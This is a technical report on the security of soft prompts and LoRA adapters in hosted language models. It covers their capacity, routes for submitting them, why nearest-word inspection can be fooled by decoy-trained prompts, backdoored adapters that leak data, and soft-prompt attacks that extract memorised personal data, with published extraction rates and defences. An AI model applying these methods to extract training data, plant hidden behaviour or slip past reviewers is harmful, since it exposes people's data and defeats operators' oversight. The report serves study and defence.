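# Security Risks of Soft Prompts and Adapters in Deployed Language Models, and the Disclosure of Attacks

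## What soft prompts are and how they reach a deployed model

A soft prompt is a short list of numerical vectors that a developer places in a language model's input to steer its output. An automatic training procedure finds these vectors, which need not correspond to any word. The model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in its original training, do not change. Researchers at Stanford and Google developed the technique in 2021 as a way to fit one large model to many tasks by training only a small set of numbers for each. An adapter, which serves the same purpose from inside the model, is a small file of trained parameters that a developer adds to the unchanged weights.

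Soft prompts and adapters let people who did not build a model add parameters to it after it is deployed. These people may be paying customers, volunteers who share files on a public website, or attackers. Parameters designed by an attacker can make a model output memorised text, undo its safety training, plant hidden behaviour in it or crash the server that runs it.

### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token an ID number. The model looks up each number in a table that holds one vector per token, called the token's embedding. Every later computation starts from these embeddings. All embeddings in a given model have the same length, written d. In T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, d is 4,096.

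The model's later computation doesn't require a vector to come from the embedding table. The documentation for vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models on servers, states in *Prompt Embedding Inputs* that the model can process vectors outside its token vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a soft prompt can lie anywhere between them.

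Prompt tuning is the procedure that finds a useful soft prompt. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, set it out as follows. An input of n tokens becomes a matrix X with n rows and d columns. The developer creates a second matrix P with L rows and d columns, where L is the length of the soft prompt, and joins the two into one matrix [P; X] with L + n rows. The model processes this matrix exactly as it would process ordinary text. The developer then measures how much probability the model gave to the correct answer y, and computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each number would raise or lower that probability. In its simplest form, one training step is

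P ← P + η · ∇P log p(y | [P; X])

where η is a small step size. Ordinary fine-tuning would apply such a step to every weight in the model. Prompt tuning applies it only to the L × d numbers in P, and the model is therefore called a frozen model.

Lester and colleagues trained each soft prompt for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples per step, and tested the results on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. Prompt tuning did worse than full fine-tuning on small versions of T5 but equally well at 11 billion parameters. The largest model also performed well with a soft prompt of a single vector, while most smaller ones needed more. Very little added material can therefore change a large model's behaviour on a task, but this does not mean that a soft prompt can make the model produce any output whatever.

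### Counting the parameters

A soft prompt of L vectors, each of dimension d, contains L × d numbers. For T5-XXL, where d is 4,096, five vectors contain 20,480 numbers, and the 100 vectors that Lester and colleagues used by default contain 409,600. Full fine-tuning produces a new copy of all 11 billion of the model's parameters.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the most common kind of adapter and falls between these sizes. As its inventors describe in *LoRA* (2021), it leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A. For an input x the layer then computes

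y = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, which *BLoB* (2024) gives as an example, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Together they hold 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W₀. An adapter normally covers many matrices, so the comparison below assumes one hundred of this size, with each number stored in two bytes.

| What the developer trains | Numbers trained | Share of 11 billion | Storage |
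|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 5 vectors | 20,480 | 0.0002% | 41 KB |
| Soft prompt, 100 vectors | 409,600 | 0.004% | 0.8 MB |
| LoRA adapter, rank 8, 100 matrices | 6,553,600 | 0.06% | 13 MB |
| Full fine-tuning | 11 billion | 100% | 22 GB |

A soft prompt can fit in a single web request, and an adapter is small enough to download in seconds. That convenience is much of the reason people use adapters, but it is also part of the risk.

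A soft prompt takes up positions in the input, so it adds some computation to every request, which *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of these methods, lists as a drawback. With LoRA, an operator can avoid extra computation by adding the product BA to W₀ once and storing the sum, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes. The adapter is then no longer a separate part that someone could inspect or switch off.

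Prefix-tuning is closely related to prompt tuning. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the vectors from the layer below. Prompt tuning supplies trained vectors at the bottom of the stack, and the model computes the rest. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) supplied trained values at every layer, which came to about 0.1% of the model's parameters in their main experiments. They argued that this gives more control than tuning the input embeddings alone. It also needs deeper access to the model, because an interface that accepts only input embeddings cannot take values for higher layers. To keep users' data separate, Li and Liang suggested giving each user a prefix trained only on that user's data. Requests from several users could still be processed in one batch, so one shared model would handle parameters from many parties at once.

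### Four routes into a deployed model

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted language models and classified attackers by their access. Their classes include a user who only sends queries, a customer who uploads fine-tuning data, and a supply-chain attacker who controls training data, model files, adapters or the software that loads them. Embeddings appear in this scheme mainly as something a caller may receive from the service. The scheme has no clear place for a caller who sends embeddings or a customer who uploads a finished adapter. The following table gives each of these cases its own row.

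| Route | What the outsider controls | What the operator controls | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request carries embeddings | Every number in the vectors, for that request | The weights, the choice to accept vectors, checks on input and output | The operator, other users of the same server, people whose data the model memorised |
| A customer uploads a trained soft prompt or adapter | All the added parameters, for as long as they stay loaded | The base model, the accepted file formats and sizes, the machines | The host, the customer's own users, anyone else who uses the upload |
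| A customer uploads data and the provider trains on it | The examples and perhaps some training settings | The weights, the training process, tests of the data and of the result | The provider, users of the tuned model, third parties if safety training is lost, people who appear in the data |
| An operator installs a file from a public hub | The contents of the file, which its publisher fixed in advance | The choice of file, and the data and tools that the model can reach | The operator and its users |

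These routes differ greatly in how easily the operator can notice a problem. A provider that trains on a customer's data can read the examples first. A host that receives a finished adapter gets a file of unreadable numbers, so it must test how the model behaves with the adapter instead. Embeddings sent in a request are just as unreadable, and they arrive too often for anyone to examine each set by hand.

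When an operator installs a malicious adapter from a hub, the operator is the target. *LoRA backdoor threat* (Hepburn, 2026), an article for the software company Red Hat, describes the danger as a 35 MB adapter file that makes a trusted model secretly send out data. The publisher needs no account on the operator's system because the operator installs the file. Adapters uploaded to a hosting company can pose the same risk if the host lets customers share them.

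### Access to train and access to submit

An attacker needs different access to make hostile vectors than to use them, though discussions of these attacks often merge the two requirements. White-box access means access to a model's weights and gradients, while black-box access means access only to its inputs and outputs. Training a soft prompt usually requires white-box access, because the gradient in the formula above runs back through every layer of the model. Trial and error with black-box access could work in principle, but would take a great many queries. Using a finished soft prompt doesn't require access to the weights, only an interface that accepts vectors.

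An attacker can meet these requirements in different places if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Suppose a company hosts such a model and accepts embeddings from its users. An attacker can train vectors on a private copy and submit them to the company's server without seeing inside it. The vectors should have much the same effect on both copies because the weights are the same. This is an embedding attack, which optimises input vectors instead of words. Some papers call it a soft token attack. Its effect becomes less predictable if the company has fine-tuned its copy or surrounds the user's input with its own instructions.

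Attacks on a hosted copy of a public model are a serious risk because of what the company has added to it: private fine-tuning data, confidential instructions, connections to other systems, and a machine that other customers share. An attacker gains nothing from the public weights themselves, since anyone who has downloaded the model can already misuse it at home, where no operator is watching.

An attacker can't use a soft prompt directly against a closed model that accepts only text, because they have no access to the weights needed to train the vectors and no way to input them. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token produces a different input, which may not have the same effect. An attacker can still search for hostile text on an open model and try it on the closed one, but success depends on both models responding to it similarly.

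Fine-tuning services also weaken this protection. The customer supplies examples, and the provider computes the gradients on its own closed weights. The customer never sees the gradients but still chooses, through the examples, how training changes the model.

Access to the weights can also help defenders. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) got 1,064 of 1,200 public applications to reveal their hidden instructions through ordinary text queries. As a defence, they propose that the operator train a soft prompt and place it after the instruction not to reveal anything, so that the model gives that instruction more weight. The operator can train the soft prompt's vectors because it has the model's weights, whereas the attacker can send only text.

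### Which products accept what in late 2026

In version 0.13.0, vLLM accepted embeddings in requests only through its Completions interface, which continues a given text. Its current documentation adds the Chat Completions interface, where a caller can mix vectors and text within any message, including the system message that normally carries the operator's instructions. Neither interface accepts embeddings until the operator sets an option at start-up, which carries the warning: "Only enable this flag for trusted users!" The stated reason is that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. A company that runs vLLM for its own staff can meet that condition more easily than one that sells access to the public.

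NVIDIA offers the same function in NIM, its packaged model server. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, it works only when NIM runs on vLLM, and the operator must again switch it on. For Dynamo, another of its serving products, NVIDIA recommends embeddings as a privacy measure because the user's text need not reach the inference server. This gives operators a legitimate reason to enable the interface. The privacy gain seems small if the vectors are copied unchanged from the model's embedding table, because anyone with the table, which is public for open-weight models, can match each vector to its token.

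Support for stored soft prompts, by contrast, has declined. vLLM once had an option for loading them, called "prompt adapter", but Red Hat now lists it as having no effect because the underlying function has been removed. IBM deprecated prompt tuning in the hosted version of watsonx, its platform for business customers, on 19 June 2025 (IBM, *What's new for watsonx as a Service*). For the version that customers install themselves, *Watsonx.ai v2.3 is now generally available* (Tripathy, 2025) announced the removal of the method in December 2025. Upgrading to v2.3 also deletes existing prompt-tuned deployments. IBM listed LoRA among its tuning methods while it was phasing out prompt tuning.

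Services that accept adapter uploads remain easy to find. Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters*, updated in August 2026, invites Workers AI customers to upload their own adapters. According to its *Custom Models* page, the hosting company Fireworks AI accepts LoRA files with ranks from 4 to 64 and refuses adapters that modify the embedding table. A customer can publish a model so that anyone with a Fireworks account may deploy it. The page restricts uploaded adapters to dedicated machines, but another version of the documentation also offers shared "serverless" machines for some base models, in preview and on request. The difference matters for the table above because a dedicated machine limits how many other customers a bad adapter can reach. Fireworks AI can either merge an adapter into the base model or load several adapters on top of one base model.

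Operators who run their own servers have more freedom in how they load adapters, but less protection. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes loading adapters at start-up, adding them while the server runs, and fetching them from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for model files, when a request names one. For fetched adapters, the operator sets a list of permitted repositories. vLLM advises against changing adapters on a running production server unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted, and calls remote downloads insecure.

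Apple let developers train LoRA adapters of about 160 MB for the language model built into its devices and, with its permission, distribute them in apps, but it has since withdrawn this option. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* now lists toolkit version 26.0.0 as the last one and as incompatible with version 27 of the company's operating systems. A reply to a developer's question in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that support for adapters ends with version 26. Devices that still run version 26 can continue to use them.

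OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, the best-known case of customers supplying data for training on closed weights. According to its deprecation schedule, OpenAI closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027. Models already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base model, which is scheduled for 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions.

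## How much a soft prompt can control, and why it cannot be read

Even a very short soft prompt can do harm, since a single trained vector can make a model output a long, exact text. Soft prompts are much worse at teaching a model a task unlike those it learned in its original training. An operator cannot find out what a soft prompt does by looking up the words closest to its vectors, because whoever trains it can choose those words almost freely.

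### Why a vector can hold more than a word

A text prompt is made of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 128,256 tokens, so there are 128,256 possible one-token prompts. If the model always picks the most probable next token and gets no other input, each prompt leads to exactly one output, so one-token prompts can produce at most 128,256 different outputs. A soft prompt vector does not have this limit because each of its 4,096 numbers can vary separately.

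*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) compared text prompts with soft prompts on LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The 32,000 possible one-token prompts produced 24,426 different completions. Varying a single vector instead produced 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and the search was not exhaustive. The paper also proves that one vector can select any output of a given length in a suitably built transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Petrov, Torr and Bibi chose that transformer's weights by hand, so the proof does not show that an ordinary trained model can be steered so completely.

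Counting bits gives a rough upper limit on how many tokens one vector could specify in a real model. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, enough to specify about 3,860 arbitrary tokens.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar counting argument for word prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. There are far more long answers than short prompts, so for any model, some answers can't be produced by a much shorter prompt. Soft prompts have the same kind of limit, but it is thousands of answer tokens per vector.

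Good soft prompts are also easier to find than good word prompts. Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best word prompt within a length limit is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Gradient training often finds a good soft prompt, though it does not guarantee the best one.

### The capacity of a single vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this capacity frozen models can use. For each passage, they placed one vector before the text and trained it to make the model predict every token that followed. They used 50 passages from old books at each length and recorded the greatest length at which the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. The model received the correct text up to each point, which makes the test slightly easier than writing the passage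 unaided. At 100% accuracy the two tests are equivalent, because the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

The table shows their results for five models alongside the upper limit calculated from the bit count. Pythia is a family of open models for research.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Ceiling, in tokens | Book text, in tokens | Random words, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 787 | 80 | 65 |
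| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 1,049 | 96 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,098 | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 1,931 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 3,862 | 1,568 | 792 |

Vector length alone does not explain the differences. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B use vectors of the same length, but the Llama model reproduced about three times as much book text. Mamba-130M, a small non-transformer model, reproduced only 32 tokens.

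Ordinary prose is partly predictable, so Llama-3.1-8B would have predicted many of the tokens correctly without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues calculated that the vector added about 1,094 correct tokens on average, or 28% of the ceiling. Familiarity with the books made little difference, since the model also reached 1,568 tokens on fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, too late for its training data. The most telling result is the 792 tokens of random words, because the model could not use grammar or a story to predict them.

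The amount of text a soft prompt can hold grows almost in proportion to its number of vectors. Sixteen vectors made Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens. Training takes at most 10 to 20 minutes per passage on one data-centre GPU, even for the larger models and longer texts.

Whoever trains a vector to make a model output a particular text must already have that text. The vector supplies the text to the model and takes slightly more storage than an ordinary file of the text would. Because a soft prompt can make a model output even random strings, what a model outputs under a soft prompt is weak evidence of what it memorised.

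### What a prefix changes inside an attention head

The limits of soft prompts come from attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. Each layer contains several attention heads. For a token at position i, a head computes a score sᵢⱼ for every position j and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)

The head's output tᵢ is the weighted average of vectors vⱼ, each computed from the token at position j:

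tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Now suppose that someone adds one trained vector p in front of the content. The head computes a score sᵢₚ for it, and this score joins the sum in the denominator. The weight on the new vector is

αᵢ = exp(sᵢₚ) / (exp(sᵢₚ) + Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ))

The scores between content tokens stay as they were. Each content weight therefore shrinks by the same factor, from Aᵢⱼ to (1 − αᵢ)Aᵢⱼ, and the output becomes

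tᵢ′ = (1 − αᵢ)tᵢ + αᵢvₚ

The central result of Petrov and colleagues is that the prefix scales down the attention head's original output and adds a bias in the fixed direction vₚ. If a head gave two content tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the prefix takes half of the total weight, those weights fall to 0.4 and 0.1. The first token still counts four times as much as the second, and no choice of p can change that ratio in this layer. Full fine-tuning and LoRA can change it because they can alter the matrices that produce the attention scores.

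Petrov and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with prefix-tuning on a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, which requires the attention head to attend to large numbers first. Prefix-tuning failed to do so, and the head continued to attend to small numbers first.

Each vector added to a prefix adds a bias direction. In the models that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, the attention head divided its attention among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way for every input, so most of the extra freedom went unused. Li and Liang had already found that performance rose with prefix length up to about 200 positions for summarising and 10 for turning tables into text, then fell slightly.

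The derivation assumes that the content vectors entering the layer are unchanged, which is true in the first layer. Later layers receive vectors that the earlier biases have altered, so their scores can change too. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that prefix-tuning changed attention patterns considerably in deep modern models and still performed badly. It attributes the poor performance to the balance between αᵢ and 1 − αᵢ, because a long prefix leaves little weight for the input and a long input does the same to the prefix.

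The practical gap is large. In their tests with few training examples, LoRA scored about 21 percentage points higher than prefix-tuning on average. That figure is the difference between their own method's leads of 29.4 points over prefix-tuning and 8.1 over LoRA. They had an incentive to show prefix-tuning doing badly, because they were promoting a replacement for it, but the industry's move towards LoRA is consistent with their result.

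### What soft prompts can and cannot teach

Mathematical results on prompt tuning can seem to contradict each other because they concern different transformers. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves both a universality theorem and a limitation theorem. The universality theorem covers all functions from input sequences to output sequences whose output changes at a limited rate as the input changes. For any desired accuracy, there is one fixed transformer that can approximate every such function, given the right soft prompt for each one.

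The proof divides the inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite but enormous number of possible functions. It assigns a soft prompt to each function and constructs a transformer that can compute all of them, so the prompt only selects which one the transformer applies.

The same paper also proves limits for transformers less suited to prompting. Under certain technical conditions, a one-layer transformer can't reproduce some very simple datasets exactly, however long the soft prompt is. Under other conditions, a soft prompt can only teach a deeper transformer invertible functions, which never give two inputs the same output. Soft prompts still work well for classification, even though a classifier that labels thousands of reviews "positive" is not invertible. This is possible because the theorem concerns exact output vectors, and a classifier only needs the right label to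 score highest.

They also compared how many trained parameters prompt tuning and LoRA need to make a single-layer transformer memorise n examples. Prompt tuning needs at least some fixed multiple of n, while for LoRA a fixed multiple of n is enough. Both methods could still need similar numbers of parameters, so these bounds don't establish that LoRA needs fewer.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows the limit in networks small enough to compare with a perfect predictor. The researchers trained the networks on sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a coin with its own random bias, so the networks learned to estimate the bias from the flips so far. The researchers then froze the networks' weights and trained soft prompts for new situations.

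In one test, every sequence came from a coin that landed on one side 20% of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors made the network predict the flips as well as anyone who knew the bias could. None of the 64 possible prompts made of six real flips did as well.

In another test, each sequence came from one of two coins, with biases of 20% and 80%. No soft prompt of six vectors reached the best possible performance, and extending the prompt to 25 vectors didn't fix this. Full fine-tuning and LoRA on the transformer both reached that level.

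One explanation for this treats a prompt as evidence. If a network initially treats every coin bias as equally likely, evidence can narrow its predictions to one bias, but not to exactly two. This theory covers only prompts made of real flips. Soft vectors can put a network into states that no sequence of flips produces, and some of those states are surprisingly useful. In an untrained transformer, a soft prompt brought predictions for random coins close to the optimum, though they deteriorated quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. The claim that soft prompts only bring out what training put in is therefore too strong.

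A soft prompt can force one fixed output by encoding that output in a vector, which the model then turns into tokens. A bias can do this without changing how the content tokens relate to each other. Teaching a task is harder, because the soft prompt must produce correct answers to inputs that its trainer never saw. It could in theory store a table of answers, but the table grows too fast as inputs get longer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a table for one-token inputs needs 32,000 entries, and one for two-token inputs needs about a billion. When a table would be too large, the model must compute the answer, so the soft prompt depends on computations that the model can already perform.

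This limit gives operators little protection. Petrov and colleagues found that a prefix can bring out skills from a model's original training and combine them for related tasks. An attacker does not need to teach a model anything new if the goal is something the model already knows how to do but normally refuses.

### Why the nearest words mislead

The obvious way to inspect a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the closest token in the model's vocabulary and read the result. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this reading can be completely wrong. They trained soft prompts with two goals at once: to perform a task well and to stay close to the embeddings of an unrelated text, here called the decoy. In simplified form, they minimised

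task error + γ × distance from the decoy

where γ sets the importance of the second goal. They used GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, and 62 decoys. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. The table compares the results with those of soft prompts trained for the task alone. Overlap measures how closely the nearest words matched the decoy.

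| Task | Accuracy without decoy | Accuracy with decoy | Overlap with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question calls for | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

On the first four tasks, the soft prompts lost at most 2% of their accuracy in relative terms, and their nearest words matched the decoy almost completely. Results on the last task were slightly worse on both measures. The nearest words to one soft prompt that graded film reviews looked like a few lines of computer code. Another soft prompt sorted news stories by topic, but its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. The decoy can even contradict the task, for example by describing how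 to reverse the sentiment of a review.

When Khashabi and colleagues used a correct description of the task as the target text, accuracy fell about as much as it did with irrelevant texts.

Their explanation is that every token has a region of space around it in which it is the nearest token, and each region contains infinitely many vectors. An inspector who looks up any vector in a region gets the same word, but the model processes the exact numbers, and its many layers can turn small differences into very different outputs. This works less well with very short prompts. With four vectors, the overlap with the decoy stayed below 60%, while with 14 or more the match was nearly perfect.

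The disguise was easier in larger models. On film reviews, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to 0.2% in the largest (1.5 billion). These models are small by current standards, but the geometric argument applies to any model that takes vectors as input, and a modern model has many more layers to amplify small differences.

### What a reviewer can check

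Someone who receives a soft prompt from a customer or supplier should therefore not treat its nearest words as evidence that it is safe. Khashabi and colleagues describe a supplier who sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt's nearest words describe a fair assessment, but the prompt marks down members of a minority group. A customer who reads those words and tries a few applications may not notice the bias, especially if none of the applications come from that group.

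A list of known malicious soft prompts would not help much either, because an attacker can produce a new version of a blocked prompt by training it again from a different random starting point. When Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors this way for the same 64-token passage, two of them were often no more alike than vectors for different passages.

Limiting the number of vectors reduces how much text a soft prompt can carry, but a single vector can still carry more than a thousand tokens in an 8-billion-parameter model. Converting every vector to its nearest token before use would be more thorough, because the model would then receive only text that the reviewer can read. But it would also ruin most legitimate soft prompts, which work because their vectors are not ordinary tokens.

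The reviewer therefore has to rely on behavioural tests, as with uploaded adapters. These tests can reveal faults on the inputs the reviewer thinks to try, but can easily miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger. Researchers have developed special scanners for this reason. Where possible, the reviewer could instead ask for the training data, read it, and train a new soft prompt on it.

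### Moving a soft prompt to another model

A soft prompt is specific to the model it was trained on. A model can't accept a soft prompt whose vectors differ in length from its own. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, uses vectors of 2,048 numbers, while Llama-3.1-8B uses vectors of 4,096. Even when the lengths match, the same vector can have unrelated effects in two models, because each model learns its own embeddings and weights.

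There is little direct evidence on transfer. Genewein and colleagues list as an open question whether soft prompts can work across models, perhaps with extra constraints during training. An experiment by Kuratov and colleagues gives some reason for doubt even within a single model. They took pairs of vectors that each reproduced the same passage perfectly and tested points on the straight line between them. Every line they examined contained points where the model made errors. Good solutions are therefore not simply spread across one large region, although the experiment doesn't show how small a change can break one.

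Poor transfer does not hinder an attacker who can train on an exact copy of a hosted open-weight model.

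## Extracting memorised and deleted training data

A soft prompt can make a model reproduce more of its training text than an ordinary prompt does. In tests on GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model from 2021, soft prompts raised the share of passages that the model completed word for word from 45–51% to 54–65%. Soft prompts can also recover some information that a developer has tried to delete. Such results count as extraction only if the attacker did not put the answer into the soft prompt while training it, and researchers disagree about which experiments meet that condition.

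### How researchers measure extraction

Training-data extraction means making a model reproduce text it memorised in training. In the targeted form, the attacker has the beginning of a passage and wants the rest. *Ethicist* (Zhang, Wen and Huang, 2023) shows a case in which GPT-Neo 1.3B completed a passage with people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

Researchers measure extraction by splitting a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix. They give the model the prefix and count a success only if it generates the suffix exactly, so one wrong token in 50 is a failure. The exact extraction rate is the share of test passages on which the model succeeds.

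Most of the experiments below use a public benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, an 800 GB collection of text on which GPT-Neo was trained. Each passage has a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The benchmark includes only passages that the model can complete exactly when it gets a long enough prefix. Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes extraction rates higher than they would be for randomly chosen text. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean the model has memorised half of the Pile.

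### Training a soft prompt on known passages

In *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023) trained soft prompts to extract text from two versions of GPT-Neo, with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They assume that the attacker has white-box access and already holds some of the training text. The second assumption is realistic for models trained largely on public web pages.

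The attacker tunes a soft prompt on known passages, using each passage's prefix as the input and its suffix as the correct answer. The training loss covers only the suffix tokens, because those are what the attacker wants the model to produce. Ozdayi and colleagues trained the soft prompt on 14,000 passages and tested it on 1,000 others, whose suffixes were not used in training. They repeated this with five random splits.

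Adding a soft prompt of 100 vectors to the prefix raised the exact extraction rate from 16.9% to 25.8% on the smaller model and from 45.0% to 54.3% on the larger one, compared with using the prefix alone. This is probably because the soft prompt acts as a general instruction to continue a passage as it appeared in the training data, rather than as a store of particular passages.

The soft prompt helped most when the attacker knew little of the passage, and its advantage over the baseline shrank as the prefix grew longer. Adding vectors to the soft prompt stopped helping at about 100. The results above come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Switching to beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and compares their total probability, helped almost as much as the soft prompt and raised the extraction rate on the larger model to 61.4%.

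Ozdayi and colleagues also report results for two GPT-2 models that were not trained on the Pile. Given only the prefix, the 124-million-parameter model completed 0.4% of passages of the same kind, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 1.9%. Few of the suffixes are therefore easy to guess. The control is only partial, because the GPT-2 models did not receive a soft prompt.

### A defence made of one vector

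The same method can also reduce extraction. Ozdayi and colleagues propose a defence in which the provider trains a single-vector soft prompt and adds it to every request. The provider first chooses a threshold θ for the loss, which is low when the model predicts a suffix well. Training raises the loss on a known passage when it is below θ and lowers it when it is above θ, ending once the average loss reaches θ.

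A higher threshold gives more privacy but worse text, as the table shows for the larger model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Threshold θ | Exact extraction rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.0% | 9.21 |
| 0.5 | 10.8% | 9.76 |
| 0.75 | 2.2% | 10.27 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.78 |

The defence's strongest setting cut extraction by 97.7% and raised perplexity by 16.9% in a test where the attacker could only send text prefixes. Ozdayi and colleagues never tested the defence against their own white-box attack, since an attacker who holds the weights can leave the defensive vector out.

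A server that accepts embeddings falls between these two cases. The provider can still add its defensive vector to each request, but the caller can send vectors trained on a public copy of the model, perhaps with the defensive vector already in place. Operators should not assume that the defence would work on such a server.

### Later attacks on the same benchmark

Three later papers improved on this attack. The table shows their results on GPT-Neo 1.3B with 50-token prefixes. Each baseline comes from the same paper as the attack beside it. The papers used different test passages and decoding methods, so small differences between rows mean little.

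| Attack | Without soft prompt | With soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ozdayi and colleagues, 2023 | 45.0% | 54.3% |
| Ethicist, 2023 | 50.9% | 62.8% |
| Dynamic soft prompts, 2024 | 46.0% | 65.1% |
| CoSPED, 2025 | 45.0% | 65.2% |

Ethicist gives extra weight during training to the five suffix tokens with the highest loss, because a single unlikely token can keep the model from producing the whole suffix. Suppose that a model gives 49 of 50 suffix tokens a probability of 99% each and the remaining token a probability of 5%. The average loss is low, but random sampling will produce the whole suffix only about 3% of the time. The extra weighting added only about 1.5 percentage points to the extraction rate, which ordinary prompt tuning had already raised by 9.5 points.

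Its other change addresses a problem that benchmarks hide. A real attacker does not have the true suffix and so cannot tell a correct output from an invented one. Ethicist samples 100 suffixes for each prefix and scores each distinct suffix i as

Cᵢ = rᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼpⱼ

where rᵢ is the number of times the suffix appeared and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives it. Correct predictions appeared 85 times out of 100 on average, and wrong ones 30 times. An attacker who works down the list from the highest score and stops after 100 mistakes would recover 53.8% of the test suffixes, compared with 38.0% without a soft prompt. For more than 30% of the prefixes, none of the 100 samples was correct.

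In *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed soft prompt with a small transformer that reads each prefix and generates a soft prompt for it. The gain was largest on the smallest model, GPT-Neo 125M, where the extraction rate was 18.9% without a soft prompt, 23.9% with a fixed one and 42.1% with a generated one. When the researchers gave the generator the same input for every passage, its advantage over a fixed soft prompt disappeared, so that advantage came from adapting the soft prompt to the prefix.

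A generator adds many more trained parameters than a fixed soft prompt, and training might fit them to what Pile text usually looks like. The best check would be to run the attack on a model not trained on the Pile, but Wang and colleagues tested only models trained on it, using test passages from the same collection.

Their results on code show how much the choice of passages matters. They tested StarCoderBase, a family of code-writing models, on files drawn at random from its training data. The 7-billion-parameter version completed 9.1% of these passages without a soft prompt and 11.0% with dynamic soft prompts. Pythia-6.9B, a model of similar size, went from 56.1% to 70.2% on the benchmark of extractable Pile passages. Differences between code and prose may explain some of this gap, but the lower rates are probably a better guide to what an attacker would get from an arbitrary passage.

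In *CoSPED*, Yang, Fok and Thing (2025) tried 16 combinations of training objectives and added a rule for choosing among several outputs. They compared their method with Ethicist and the original attack, but not with dynamic soft prompts, which had reached nearly the same extraction rate as CoSPED on GPT-Neo 1.3B. On Pythia-1.4B, CoSPED extracted 51.7% of the suffixes. Wang and colleagues had reported 61.7% on that model with dynamic soft prompts, although the two teams prepared the passages differently.

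CoSPED's results also show that knowing more of the passage helps an attacker more than a longer soft prompt does. With a 20-vector soft prompt, the extraction rate on GPT-Neo was 55.7% for a 50-token prefix and 94.8% for a 150-token prefix. Increasing the soft prompt to 100 vectors with the 50-token prefix raised the rate only to 64.5%.

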